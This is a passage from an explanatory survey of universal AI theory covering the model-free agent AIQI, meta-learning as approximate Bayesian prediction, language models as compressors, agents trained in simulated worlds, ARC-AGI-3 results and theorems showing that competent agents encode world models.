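This process can stall if the robot never fetches the key. Kim and Lee note that the original proof of Self-AIXI's asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions, including one about the agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take. They replace these assumptions with a small, constant probability $\tau$ of acting at random, and prove that the value the agent gives up eventually stays below a small $\varepsilon$ that depends on $\tau$.

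### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment to calculate the consequences of its predicted actions. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts its future reward directly. Researchers call an agent "model-free" if it learns the value of actions without predicting what it will observe. AIQI is the first model-free agent proved to be asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in general environments. A program in its mixture may still simulate the building to predict the reward, but the algorithm doesn't require this.

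The quantity AIQI predicts is its return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps:

$$(1-\gamma)\left(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{t+H-1}\right).$$

AIQI rounds this down to a multiple of $1/M$, so only $M$ values are possible. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Insert the returns from earlier steps into the history, next to the actions that preceded them.
2. For each action now available, use a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors to calculate the probability of each possible return.
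3. Average the possible returns for each action, weighted by these probabilities.
4. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest average. Otherwise pick an action at random.

A return is complete only after $H$ steps. If the robot looks 12 days ahead, it doesn't know Monday's return until Friday of the following week. AIQI therefore inserts a return only at every $N$-th step, where $N$ is at least $H$, and uses $N$ separate predictors. On a given day, it uses the predictor whose previous returns are all complete.

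The main theorem is that if the mixture contains the true distribution of returns, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ a designer can choose settings such that, with probability 1, AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. Several AIQI agents that meet the theorem's condition also converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The true distribution depends on AIQI's own policy, which in turn depends on the mixture, so AIQI faces a version of the grain of truth problem that AIXI avoids in an ordinary single-agent environment. Reflective oracles can solve this problem.

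For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires the following settings:

| Setting | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Probability of a random action, $\tau$ | At most 0.001 |
| Possible values of the return, $M$ | At least 1,000 |
| Length of the return, $H$ | 66 steps |
| Steps between inserted returns, $N$ | At least 104 |

The proof starts from the fact that AIQI learns to predict the returns of its own behavior, including its random actions. Because AIQI always has some chance of taking any action, predictions that are accurate on its usual path are also accurate a few steps away from it. If AIQI takes an almost optimal action at every step, given how it will act later, its whole policy must be almost optimal. In the key example, a policy that uses the express elevator whenever it can but does not fetch the key would contain one clearly bad choice, and AIQI would correct it.

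The random actions are too rare for this argument to give a useful guarantee of how soon AIQI will do well. With the settings above and two actions, a sequence of 39 particular random actions has a probability of about $10^{-129}$. The proof has to cover such sequences, so its guarantee applies only once the predictors' errors are about that small. AIQI may do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

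Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI eventually does nearly as well as a Bayes-optimal agent by the standard of the agent's own mixture. Unlike AIXI, however, it can fail to learn from data that another policy collected. Suppose a careless technician steers the robot. The stairs earn 0.3 per trip, while the elevator earns 1 with the correct three-digit code and 0 otherwise. The technician enters the code correctly on 15% of elevator trips. AIQI learns that the elevator has earned 0.15 on average, so it would choose the stairs. AIXI could learn from the same data how the code works and plan to enter it correctly every time.

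To test the idea, Kim and Lee built AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context trees, and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They ran each test eight times. Given the same limited computing time, AIQI-CTW did better on all three tasks because it doesn't need to simulate possible futures before each move.

The comparison shows an advantage in speed rather than in final performance. Kim and Lee gave MC-AIXI-CTW 200 simulated futures per move in rock-paper-scissors and, to keep the running time manageable, only 40 in the grid. In 2011 it had needed 5,000 and 500, respectively, to come close to the optimum. Kim and Lee's settings also don't meet the theorem's conditions. The proof requires a gap between $N$ and $H$, but they set the two equal. The theorem always requires $M$ to be more than 10, but they used $M = 9$ in two of the games.

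### The search for a broad and tractable prior

The agents that run on real computers all use narrow classes of hypotheses, and agents with broad classes are far too slow. Vanessa Kosoy distinguishes two standards for judging progress. An algorithm is weakly feasible if it runs in a reasonable time when there are only a few hypotheses and planning is easy under each one. It is strongly feasible if it can also handle a class too large to go through one hypothesis at a time.

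Thompson sampling is weakly feasible for a hundred small mazes. But a class of all 40-bit programs has about a trillion members, so checking each one is much too slow. The running time of a strongly feasible algorithm would grow with the length of the description (40 bits) rather than the number of hypotheses (a trillion). Context-tree weighting achieves this for prediction, but only because its hypotheses are trees that share parts, a structure that ordinary programs lack.

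A program can be short and fast but still hard to learn. For example, a short program can quickly encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret 128-bit key and print the results. Anyone who knows the key can predict every digit, but predicting them without it amounts to breaking the cipher, which is infeasible if the cipher is secure. A tractable prior must therefore leave out some short, fast programs, or at least come without a guarantee that the agent will learn them.

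In Kosoy's research program, the goal is a "frugal universal prior," which covers a very wide range of hypotheses but still allows efficient learning. One direction is to build hypotheses from simple components in a restricted language, so that an algorithm can learn the components separately. Planning must also be tractable, because an agent that predicts well may still be unable to find a good policy.

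Human brains learn a great deal with limited computing power, which suggests that a useful prior of this kind exists for the actual world, though not for every computable environment. Large neural networks also learn from enormous classes of hypotheses with a practical amount of computation, although nobody has described precisely which environments they can learn.

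## Neural networks trained across many environments

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps to reduce a measure of error. To prepare a network for many buildings, a designer generates many of them, lets the network predict or act in each, and adjusts the parameters to improve the average result. The designer doesn't need a list of hypotheses or Bayes' rule. Researchers call this method meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn about a new building. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network adapts to a building only through its memory of what has happened there.

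### Why training on samples approximates Bayes' rule

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why such a network comes to behave like a Bayesian predictor. Suppose a designer generates 1,000 two-day elevator logs, half from the reliable building and half from the faulty one. On average, the elevator works on the first day in 500 of them, 400 from the reliable building and 100 from the faulty one. It works again the next day in 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, which is 340 of the 500, or 68%. After seeing a working elevator on the first day, the network therefore minimizes its average loss by predicting a 68% chance that it works on the second. The Bayesian robot calculated the same number from its prior. The network can learn it without labels identifying the building, because the logs contain each history in the right proportions.

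The general argument takes one line. If the designer draws environment $\nu$ with probability $w(\nu)$, the average log loss of a predictor $\pi$ is

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\sum_x \nu(x)\big[-\log_2 \pi(x)\big] = \sum_x \xi(x)\big[-\log_2\pi(x)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is the mixture of all the environments. The right-hand side is lowest when $\pi=\xi$, so a perfectly trained network is the Bayesian mixture, and the training distribution takes the place of the prior. The network must have a memory for this to work. Without one, it could do no better than to predict 50% every day. It must also be large enough to represent the mixture, and training must find the right parameters.

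### A coin-flip predictor

Ortega and colleagues tested the idea on coins with unknown biases, spread evenly between "always tails" and "always heads." After $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails, the Bayesian prediction for another head is

$$\frac{n_H+1}{n_H+n_T+2}.$$

After three heads and one tail, for example, the probability of heads on the next flip is 4/6, or 67%. The network was an LSTM, a design that carries memory from one step to the next, and had only 20 memory cells. It trained on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten flips long.

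The formula depends only on the two counts, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" should leave a predictor in the same state. When Ortega and colleagues plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, its states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of possible counts, though nobody had programmed the network to count. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to several prediction and bandit tasks. It found that trained and Bayes-optimal agents behave alike, and that one can approximately simulate the other's internal computation.

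Training on a different set of coins produces a different predictor. If every training coin had a chance of heads between 40% and 60%, the ideal prediction after three heads and one tail would be 51% instead of 67%. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a harder test, where the coin's bias changes at unknown times. The networks' total loss over 256 flips was within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact Bayesian algorithm's. But a network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as an exact Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior would.

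### Learning to act

The same method can train an agent if the measure of success is reward. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, states the goal as a single policy with the highest expected total reward across environments and tasks. Such a policy is Bayes-optimal, with the training distribution as the prior. A robot trained on two-day stays in the two buildings would learn to ride the elevator on the first day, as the Bayes-optimal robot does. It would also have the same weakness as that robot. If too few of the training buildings are reliable, ideal training would produce a robot that never tries the elevator.

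Training an agent is harder than training a predictor because nobody has the Bayes-optimal actions to use as examples. Ortega and colleagues describe a method in which the agent starts with random actions, learns to estimate the value of each action, and gradually shifts toward the actions with the highest estimates. If random actions almost never lead to the reward, as when the agent must guess a 20-digit password, it has little to learn from.

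They also describe how to train a Thompson sampling agent using an expert policy for each training environment. The network learns to predict what the expert would do, without being told which environment it is in. During training, the network's own actions, not the expert's, determine what happens next.

That detail prevents a mistake that Genewein and colleagues call a causal delusion. Suppose an expert can see whether the elevator is running, and rides only when it is. Every recorded ride then succeeds, so a network trained only on recordings of the expert learns that a ride is a sure sign of a working elevator. If the network then picks its own actions by sampling from its predictions, it treats its decision to ride as evidence that the elevator works, though it made that decision without looking. The agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also learns from its own actions,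 but those can carry real information about similar agents, while the decision to ride carries none about the elevator. Genewein and colleagues report a proof by Ortega that an agent that updates only on the world's responses can depart far from the intended actions only finitely often. No experiment has tested this agent yet.

### Training on random programs

If the training distribution acts as the prior, a designer could try to approximate Solomonoff's prior by training on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues did this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), using a small programming language with seven instructions. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. These limits prevent endless loops, and the distribution of outputs approaches Solomonoff's prior as the limits grow.

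Most random programs print something trivial, so Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled programs from a distribution that produced interesting ones 137 times as often. They proved that this preserves universality if every finite program keeps a positive probability and the probabilities meet some mild technical conditions. The new distribution is exactly the prior of some other universal machine, so choosing how to sample programs is another way of choosing a reference machine.

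They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, for 500,000 steps with 128 sequences per step. That makes 64 million sequences per network. The main comparison was between LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind today's language models, which looks back over a window of earlier symbols instead of carrying a compact memory forward. There were separate experiments on three sources of data:

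- **Context trees.** The sources were random trees of the kind that context-tree weighting averages over. The largest Transformer matched that algorithm, which is Bayes-optimal here, and the largest LSTM came close.
- **Fifteen algorithmic tasks**, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. One network had to learn all of them. Larger networks did better, and the largest Transformer did best.
- **Random programs.** All the networks had a lower loss than an upper bound calculated from the program behind each sequence, which the networks never saw. Loss rose with the length of the program, as it does for Solomonoff's predictor.

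The comparison with the exact algorithm in the first experiment is the strongest evidence. No such comparison is possible for random programs, because nobody can compute the ideal predictor, and Grau-Moya and colleagues call their upper bound loose. They also tested networks trained only on random programs on the other two sources. These networks did better than random guessing, though the gain in accuracy on the algorithmic tasks was small.

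The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while the LSTMs did much better. Context-tree weighting still works on longer sequences. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a network can match the Bayesian predictor perfectly on familiar data and still differ from it arbitrarily on unfamiliar data. Its behavior there depends on its architecture, and Bayesian theory gives no guarantee.

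### Language models as general compressors

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Genewein and colleagues treat this as meta-learning too. Each document comes from some unknown source, such as a recipe writer or a programmer, and the model has to predict from the opening what is likely to follow. People wrote these documents, so the resulting prior favors human subjects far more than a prior based on random programs does. But it is hard to define a single "task" in such a collection, and therefore hard to establish what lies outside it.

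Any predictor can compress data, because a symbol it predicts with high probability needs few bits. Researchers can therefore test a language model's breadth by having it compress files unlike anything it trained on. Genewein and colleagues report results from experiments by Delétang and colleagues on Transformers trained only on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

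| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The small Transformer more than doubled the size of images and speech, while the large one compressed them better than formats designed for the purpose. Only the models with at least a billion parameters worked across such different kinds of data. These figures exclude the model's size. Chinchilla's parameters add about 140 gigabytes to each one-gigabyte test file, so it is useless for compressing a file of that size.

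Genewein and colleagues consider language models among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far, though they think a large gap remains. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. A language model that compresses photographs well has found regularities that text and images share, but it may not weight explanations by the length of their programs, because a large stock of statistical regularities could produce the same compression results.

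There is also direct evidence that language models aren't exactly Bayesian. After one working day, the Bayesian robot gives the next ride a 68% chance of working. Its following prediction will be 76% if that ride works and 50% if it fails. Weighted by the 68% and 32% chances of those outcomes, the average is again 68%. Every Bayesian predictor has this property for data whose order doesn't matter, because its forecast can't drift up or down on average under its own probabilities. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues tested leading language models and found systematic violations of this property. This is compatible with the theory, which covers only perfectly trained networks, but theorems about Bayesian agents therefore apply to real models only approximately.

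### What a small average error can hide

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* bounds how much worse an imperfect network can predict than the ideal mixture. Suppose the network's average log loss over the training distribution exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits per sequence. Its total squared error, averaged over environments in their training proportions, is then at most $\eta\ln 2$ above the mixture's. But in a single environment with weight $w$, the extra error can be on the order of $\eta/w$, and no better general bound is possible.

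The proof considers a pattern that starts only one training log in a million. Suppose that for 10,000 days after this pattern, the network predicts 50% whatever happens. Each such prediction adds at most 1 bit to the ideal loss, so the average loss over all logs rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. No ordinary test would detect that. But in the building that always produces this pattern, the network predicts no better than a coin flip for 27 years. An exact Bayesian predictor would have adapted, because its loss depends only on the logarithm of $1/w$.

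A designer can add more of the important rare buildings to the training data, but only if someone has thought of them beforehand. If these buildings make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, their average extra error is at most on the order of $\log_2(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 1% and $\eta$ = 0.01, this is about 7.6, ignoring constants.

### Agents trained in generated worlds

A program can generate a million simulated elevators to train a robot, far more than anyone could build. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a three-dimensional simulated space in which a program generates the terrain and the multiplayer games. The agents trained there in successive generations, and each generation started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agents showed broad ability on tasks held out from training, and failed completely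 on only a small percentage of them, which people couldn't do either.

The Adaptive Agent (AdA) of 2023 added the kind of memory that meta-learning requires. It was a large Transformer trained on a vast set of generated 3D tasks. According to Genewein and colleagues, it then adapted to new tasks within a handful of attempts, about as fast as people do, while conventional reinforcement learning needs millions of steps. This speed depended on the earlier training, and the new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) continued this line of work with a generalist agent that acts in virtual worlds through a simulated body.

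Someone still has to program the generator. A more recent approach is to train a second network as the simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates the environment. Another model, the agent, takes an action, and the simulator writes what happens next. The simulator produced 4,000 environments, none of them in its own training data, for OpenClaw, an open-source software agent. Practice in these environments raised the agent's scores by 4.3 points on the Claw-Eval benchmark and 7.1 points on the QwenClawBench benchmark, without further adaptation to the domain.

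Agents that practiced in entirely fictional worlds also improved at real search tasks. Fiction has an advantage because an agent can't confuse invented facts with facts about the real world. The agent must be carrying over a way of searching. The method works well only if the simulator starts from a detailed description of the initial situation. Otherwise, its responses become less faithful and the agent improves less. Software environments are also an easy case for a language model because most of what happens in them is text, so the results don't show that a learned simulator could prepare a robot for a physical hazard such as a wet staircase.

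### ARC-AGI-3

Genewein and colleagues describe a benchmark with six interactive tasks, including tic-tac-toe, chess and crosswords, in which language models were given up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) of expert play. When asked, the models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but they failed to play it that way. More examples often didn't help. The review describes performance on interactive tasks as still brittle in early 2026.

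ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability in environments that are new to the player. Each is a small turn-based game without instructions, so the player has to learn what the moves do and what the goal is by playing. In *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, the results were very different. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives the result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

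| Model | Test setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | Standard | Under 1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Standard | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Standard | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |

These scores are strong evidence that networks trained on prediction and simulated practice can explore an unfamiliar environment. The difference of almost 30 points between Astra's two results also shows how much scores depend on the software around a model, which determines, for example, what the model sees and can keep in memory.

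The scores don't show where the ability came from. A model may have become a better learner in general, or its training may have included many similar puzzle games, making the test environments less unfamiliar than they were in March. In the theory's terms, both would improve the prior, but the second would help much less outside puzzle games. The games also pose no lasting danger, since pressing the wrong button in one doesn't stop a player from playing the next.

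### Can simulation cover the real world?

Researchers hope that with enough variety in training, the agent will be able to treat the real world as one more variation. The simulation doesn't have to match any actual building. If the robot has practiced with thousands of combinations of door weights, floor surfaces and elevator faults, a real building may fall somewhere among them, and the robot can use its memory to adapt. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues suggest that data agents generate for themselves, in simulation and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of good training data.

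Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the big world hypothesis, that the world will always be too large to model accurately, with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), that deep networks will keep converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. Convergence alone would be weak support for simulation, however, because networks that learn from similar recordings can develop similar models with the same gaps.

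For example, *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that learned driving simulators have trouble generating scenes of a car on the sidewalk, because their training data contain almost none. An agent most needs a simulator for such situations, since trying them with a real car is dangerous. The paper proposes predicting only how well a sequence of actions fits the goal, which is a simpler problem than generating images of the road ahead.

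Jeen warns that learned simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside their data. These errors harm an agent more than a predictor, because an agent looks for the action with the highest estimated value and so tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Jeen shows a related failure in a method that learns from recorded data to reach any goal in a maze. After he removed every leftward move from the data, the standard method overestimated the value of moves missing from the data and reached neither of two goals. A version that lowered its estimates for those moves reached both. This caution makes an imperfect model safer to use, but it also discourages the agent from finding out whether an unfamiliar move is good.

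The size of the world is a less decisive objection. Zhu points out that a model only needs to reproduce the properties that matter for its purpose. A delivery robot's model can omit the molecules of the elevator door. Incomplete hypotheses rest on the same reasoning and also leave most of the world unspecified. But they make explicit which parts are unspecified, whereas a simulator produces a prediction for every query, including those on which it has no data.

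Simulation helps most with traps, where the theory of exploration is weakest. A simulated robot can fall down an elevator shaft a thousand times and start again, so it can learn to recognize traps that would destroy it in a real building. This lets a designer provide much of the experience that a cautious agent would otherwise need from an advisor. But the robot learns to avoid only traps that resemble something in the simulation. For example, if simulated customers forget every accident, the robot has no reason to learn to treat customers carefully.

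Whether variety is enough therefore depends on how the real environment differs from the simulated ones. It is more likely to be enough when the real environment combines familiar features in new ways, which is mostly what the results from XLand, AdA and *Qwen-AgentWorld* cover. It is less likely to be enough when the real environment contains a mechanism that no training environment had, and an excellent average score in simulation can't rule that out. Ortega and colleagues suggest that, when the simulator is imperfect, training should give more weight to the environments in which the agent does badly. The agent then learns to explore more carefully than its average results would justify, but it earns somewhat less reward if the real environment turns out to be easy.

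## What an agent that succeeds at many tasks must have learned

Most of the theory so far predicts how well an agent will act from what it believes. We can also start from an agent that already does well at many tasks and ask what it must know about its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. People often cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 for the opposite view, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that this theorem shows only that a certain kind of optimal controller acts deterministically. A controller that does the same thing in every situation is also deterministic. Theorems published since 2024 come much closer to establishing what a successful agent must know.

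### Adapting to changes requires a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision in an environment of variables that cause one another. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must then choose well without practice. Richens and Everitt prove that, except in finely tuned environments, if the agent chooses optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its choices reveal the full causal structure behind the reward, including the probabilities.

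Suppose the lobby is usually crowded on days when the elevator fails. Either crowds overload the elevator or a failed elevator leaves people waiting in the lobby, and the same records can fit both explanations. If the manager now keeps the lobby empty, the elevator becomes more reliable only if the first explanation is true. A robot that chooses well after this change and others like it must have learned which explanation is true. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, extends this intuition from the direct causes of the agent's reward to the causes of those causes, and so on. The agent must know how each of them works.

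Mixing interventions at random makes it possible to estimate probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose the elevator works with an unknown probability $p$ and the stairs earn 0.5. A technician guarantees a working elevator with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it alone. An optimal robot switches from the stairs to the elevator when $q + (1-q)p$ reaches 0.5. If it switches at $q = 0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. A robot with regret of up to 0.01 might switch slightly earlier or later, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.22. With regret of up to 0.05, the range is 0.11 to 0.27. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose well after such interventions.

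The theorem requires robustness to changes in every variable, including those the agent can't observe, which is more than any practical test could check. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the second assumption, so it covers agents such as a robot that moves objects around a factory.

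### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know if its goals change but its environment stays the same. The environment is an MDP without a reward function. It has finitely many states and its rules never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goal is to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a particular action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

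The agent receives a goal $\psi$ and follows a policy $\pi$ for it. For every goal up to depth $n$, it must satisfy

$$\Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\pi' \text{ achieves } \psi).$$

Here $\delta$ bounds the agent's regret. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ succeeds at least 54% of the time. By the theorem, such an agent's policy determines an approximate world model, meaning an estimate of the probability of every transition from one state to another under each action.

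### Recovering one probability from the agent's choices

Suppose an examiner wants to know how likely a ride from the ground floor is to reach the top floor. The true probability is 0.8, but the examiner can learn about it only from the robot's choices. The procedure has four steps:

1. Offer the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn on a green light and then make ten rides of which at most $k$ succeed, or turn on a red light and then make ten rides of which more than $k$ succeed.
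2. Record which light the robot turns on.
3. Start with $k = 0$ and raise $k$ by one until the robot first chooses green.
4. Divide that value of $k$ by ten.

The robot can't influence whether a ride succeeds, so its best chance with each light is a binomial probability.

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes (green) | More than $k$ successes (red) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.1% | 87.9% | Red |
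| 7 | 32.2% | 67.8% | Red |
| 8 | 62.4% | 37.6% | Green |
| 9 | 89.3% | 10.7% | Green |

An optimal robot switches at $k = 8$, which gives an estimate of 0.8. This matches the true probability exactly partly by luck, since any true probability between about 0.74 and 0.84 leads to the same switch. A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ may pick the worse option if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could stay with red at $k = 8$ but must choose green at $k = 9$, so the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

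The robot's first action reveals which outcome its policy favors, so the examiner never needs to watch a ride. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model, which contains 2,000 probabilities if there are 20 states and 5 actions.

### How accurate the recovered model is

A test with $N$ rides requires goals of depth $2N+1$. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ of a transition probability $p$ satisfies

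$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $p = 0.8$, this gives the following maximum errors:

| Rides | Goal depth | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.126 | 0.179 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.126 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

Greater depth can make up for any regret below 1. When $\delta$ is small and $N$ is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of $\delta/\sqrt{N} + 1/N$.

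The procedure is weakest at estimating the probability of rare events. If one ride in 1,000 causes a breakdown, a series of 100 rides has a 90% chance of including none. An optimal robot therefore bets on "no breakdowns," and the procedure estimates their probability as zero. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with some regret or a limited depth may not need to learn such transitions, although some of them could be the most dangerous.

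An agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need a world model. A robot trying to reach the top floor takes the left elevator if it is more likely to get there than the right one, whether their chances are 80% and 60% or 30% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even knowing an optimal policy for one-step goals doesn't narrow down any single transition probability. In the extreme case where every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

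An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents first learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
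| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Increasing goal depth beyond 50 helped little, presumably because the procedure can't recover knowledge the agent lacks. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked because their average regret was low. The experiment is weaker evidence that competent agents in general contain models, because these agents were designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it.

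### Agents that randomize or can't see the state

The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic agent that sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the proof requires $\delta$ below 1/2, because a robot that always flips a fair coin between green and red has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing about its environment from its choices. The new bound is also looser. With 100 rides, $p = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, it allows an error of 0.073, compared with 0.045 for a deterministic agent.

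The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the robot is blind, so every floor seems the same to it. Because the goals have no deadline, it can still complete its ten rides by acting at random for long enough. Its only important decision is which light to turn on, and for that it needs the probability of a successful ride. The goals refer to the true floors, so the robot can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the building. The result might also fail if the robot were penalized for taking too long.

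Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most eight successes in ten rides" covers 1,013 orders of success and failure. A simpler test offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. When $p = 0.8$, an optimal robot prefers seven successes in a row (a 21% chance) to a single failure (20%), but prefers the single failure to eight successes in a row (17%). These two choices place $p$ between about 0.797 and 0.812. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$.

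*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. This is closer to how researchers measure trained generalist agents, but it weakens the conclusion. If the average regret is 0.02, the paper's bound on the average error stays above 0.02 however deep the goals are.

Nayebi also handles hidden states without assuming that goals refer to them. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Yes-or-no bets show only whether it considers an observation more likely than not. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the observation and entering lotteries with various known odds, its choices show the probability it assigns to the observation.

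### How model-free training can produce a model

A model-free algorithm such as AIQI could play the game with the two lights and eventually learn by trial and error that red succeeds more often at $k = 7$ and green at $k = 8$. It wouldn't need to calculate the chance that a single ride succeeds, but someone could still infer from its choices that this chance is between 0.74 and 0.84. "Model-free" therefore describes how the algorithm learns, and the policy it learns can still encode a model.

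Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They are right in the sense that any policy that does well on enough long goals must contain the transition probabilities, however it was trained. But as they acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model, so the agent may not imagine possible futures or plan with them. For example, a large enough lookup table would also satisfy the theorem.

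Researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it uses. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represented the positions of the pieces internally, and when the researchers altered this representation, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that it uses a representation of the current state, but a world model in the theorem's sense must also predict how the state will change.

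The recovery procedure can also expose mistaken beliefs. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. A robot trained in a simulator where elevators work 90% of the time would switch lights at a point that implies a rate of about 90%, and a designer could compare this with how often the elevators work in the real building.

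### Knowing one building and coping with many

These theorems assume that the agent is already competent and don't explain how it becomes so. They imply that learning to achieve long goals reliably is at least as hard as learning the environment's transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that can't learn those probabilities in advance will have to keep learning while it acts.

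Their theorem also covers many goals in one environment, while the delivery robot has one goal in many possible buildings. Zhu's formulation varies both, and the agent is told its task but has to infer its environment from its history. A robot could do every task very well in one building and still fail in another. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. In the lobby example, a robot can plan for any goal without knowing whether crowds cause breakdowns or breakdowns cause crowds, as long as nobody changes how the building works.

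That comparison assumes the agent must succeed in the changed environment without practice. An agent that can learn after it arrives may need to know much less. For example, the delivery robot's ten-day trial works well in both the reliable and the faulty building, but records only how many of the ten rides succeeded. That count is enough because the robot has only one goal.

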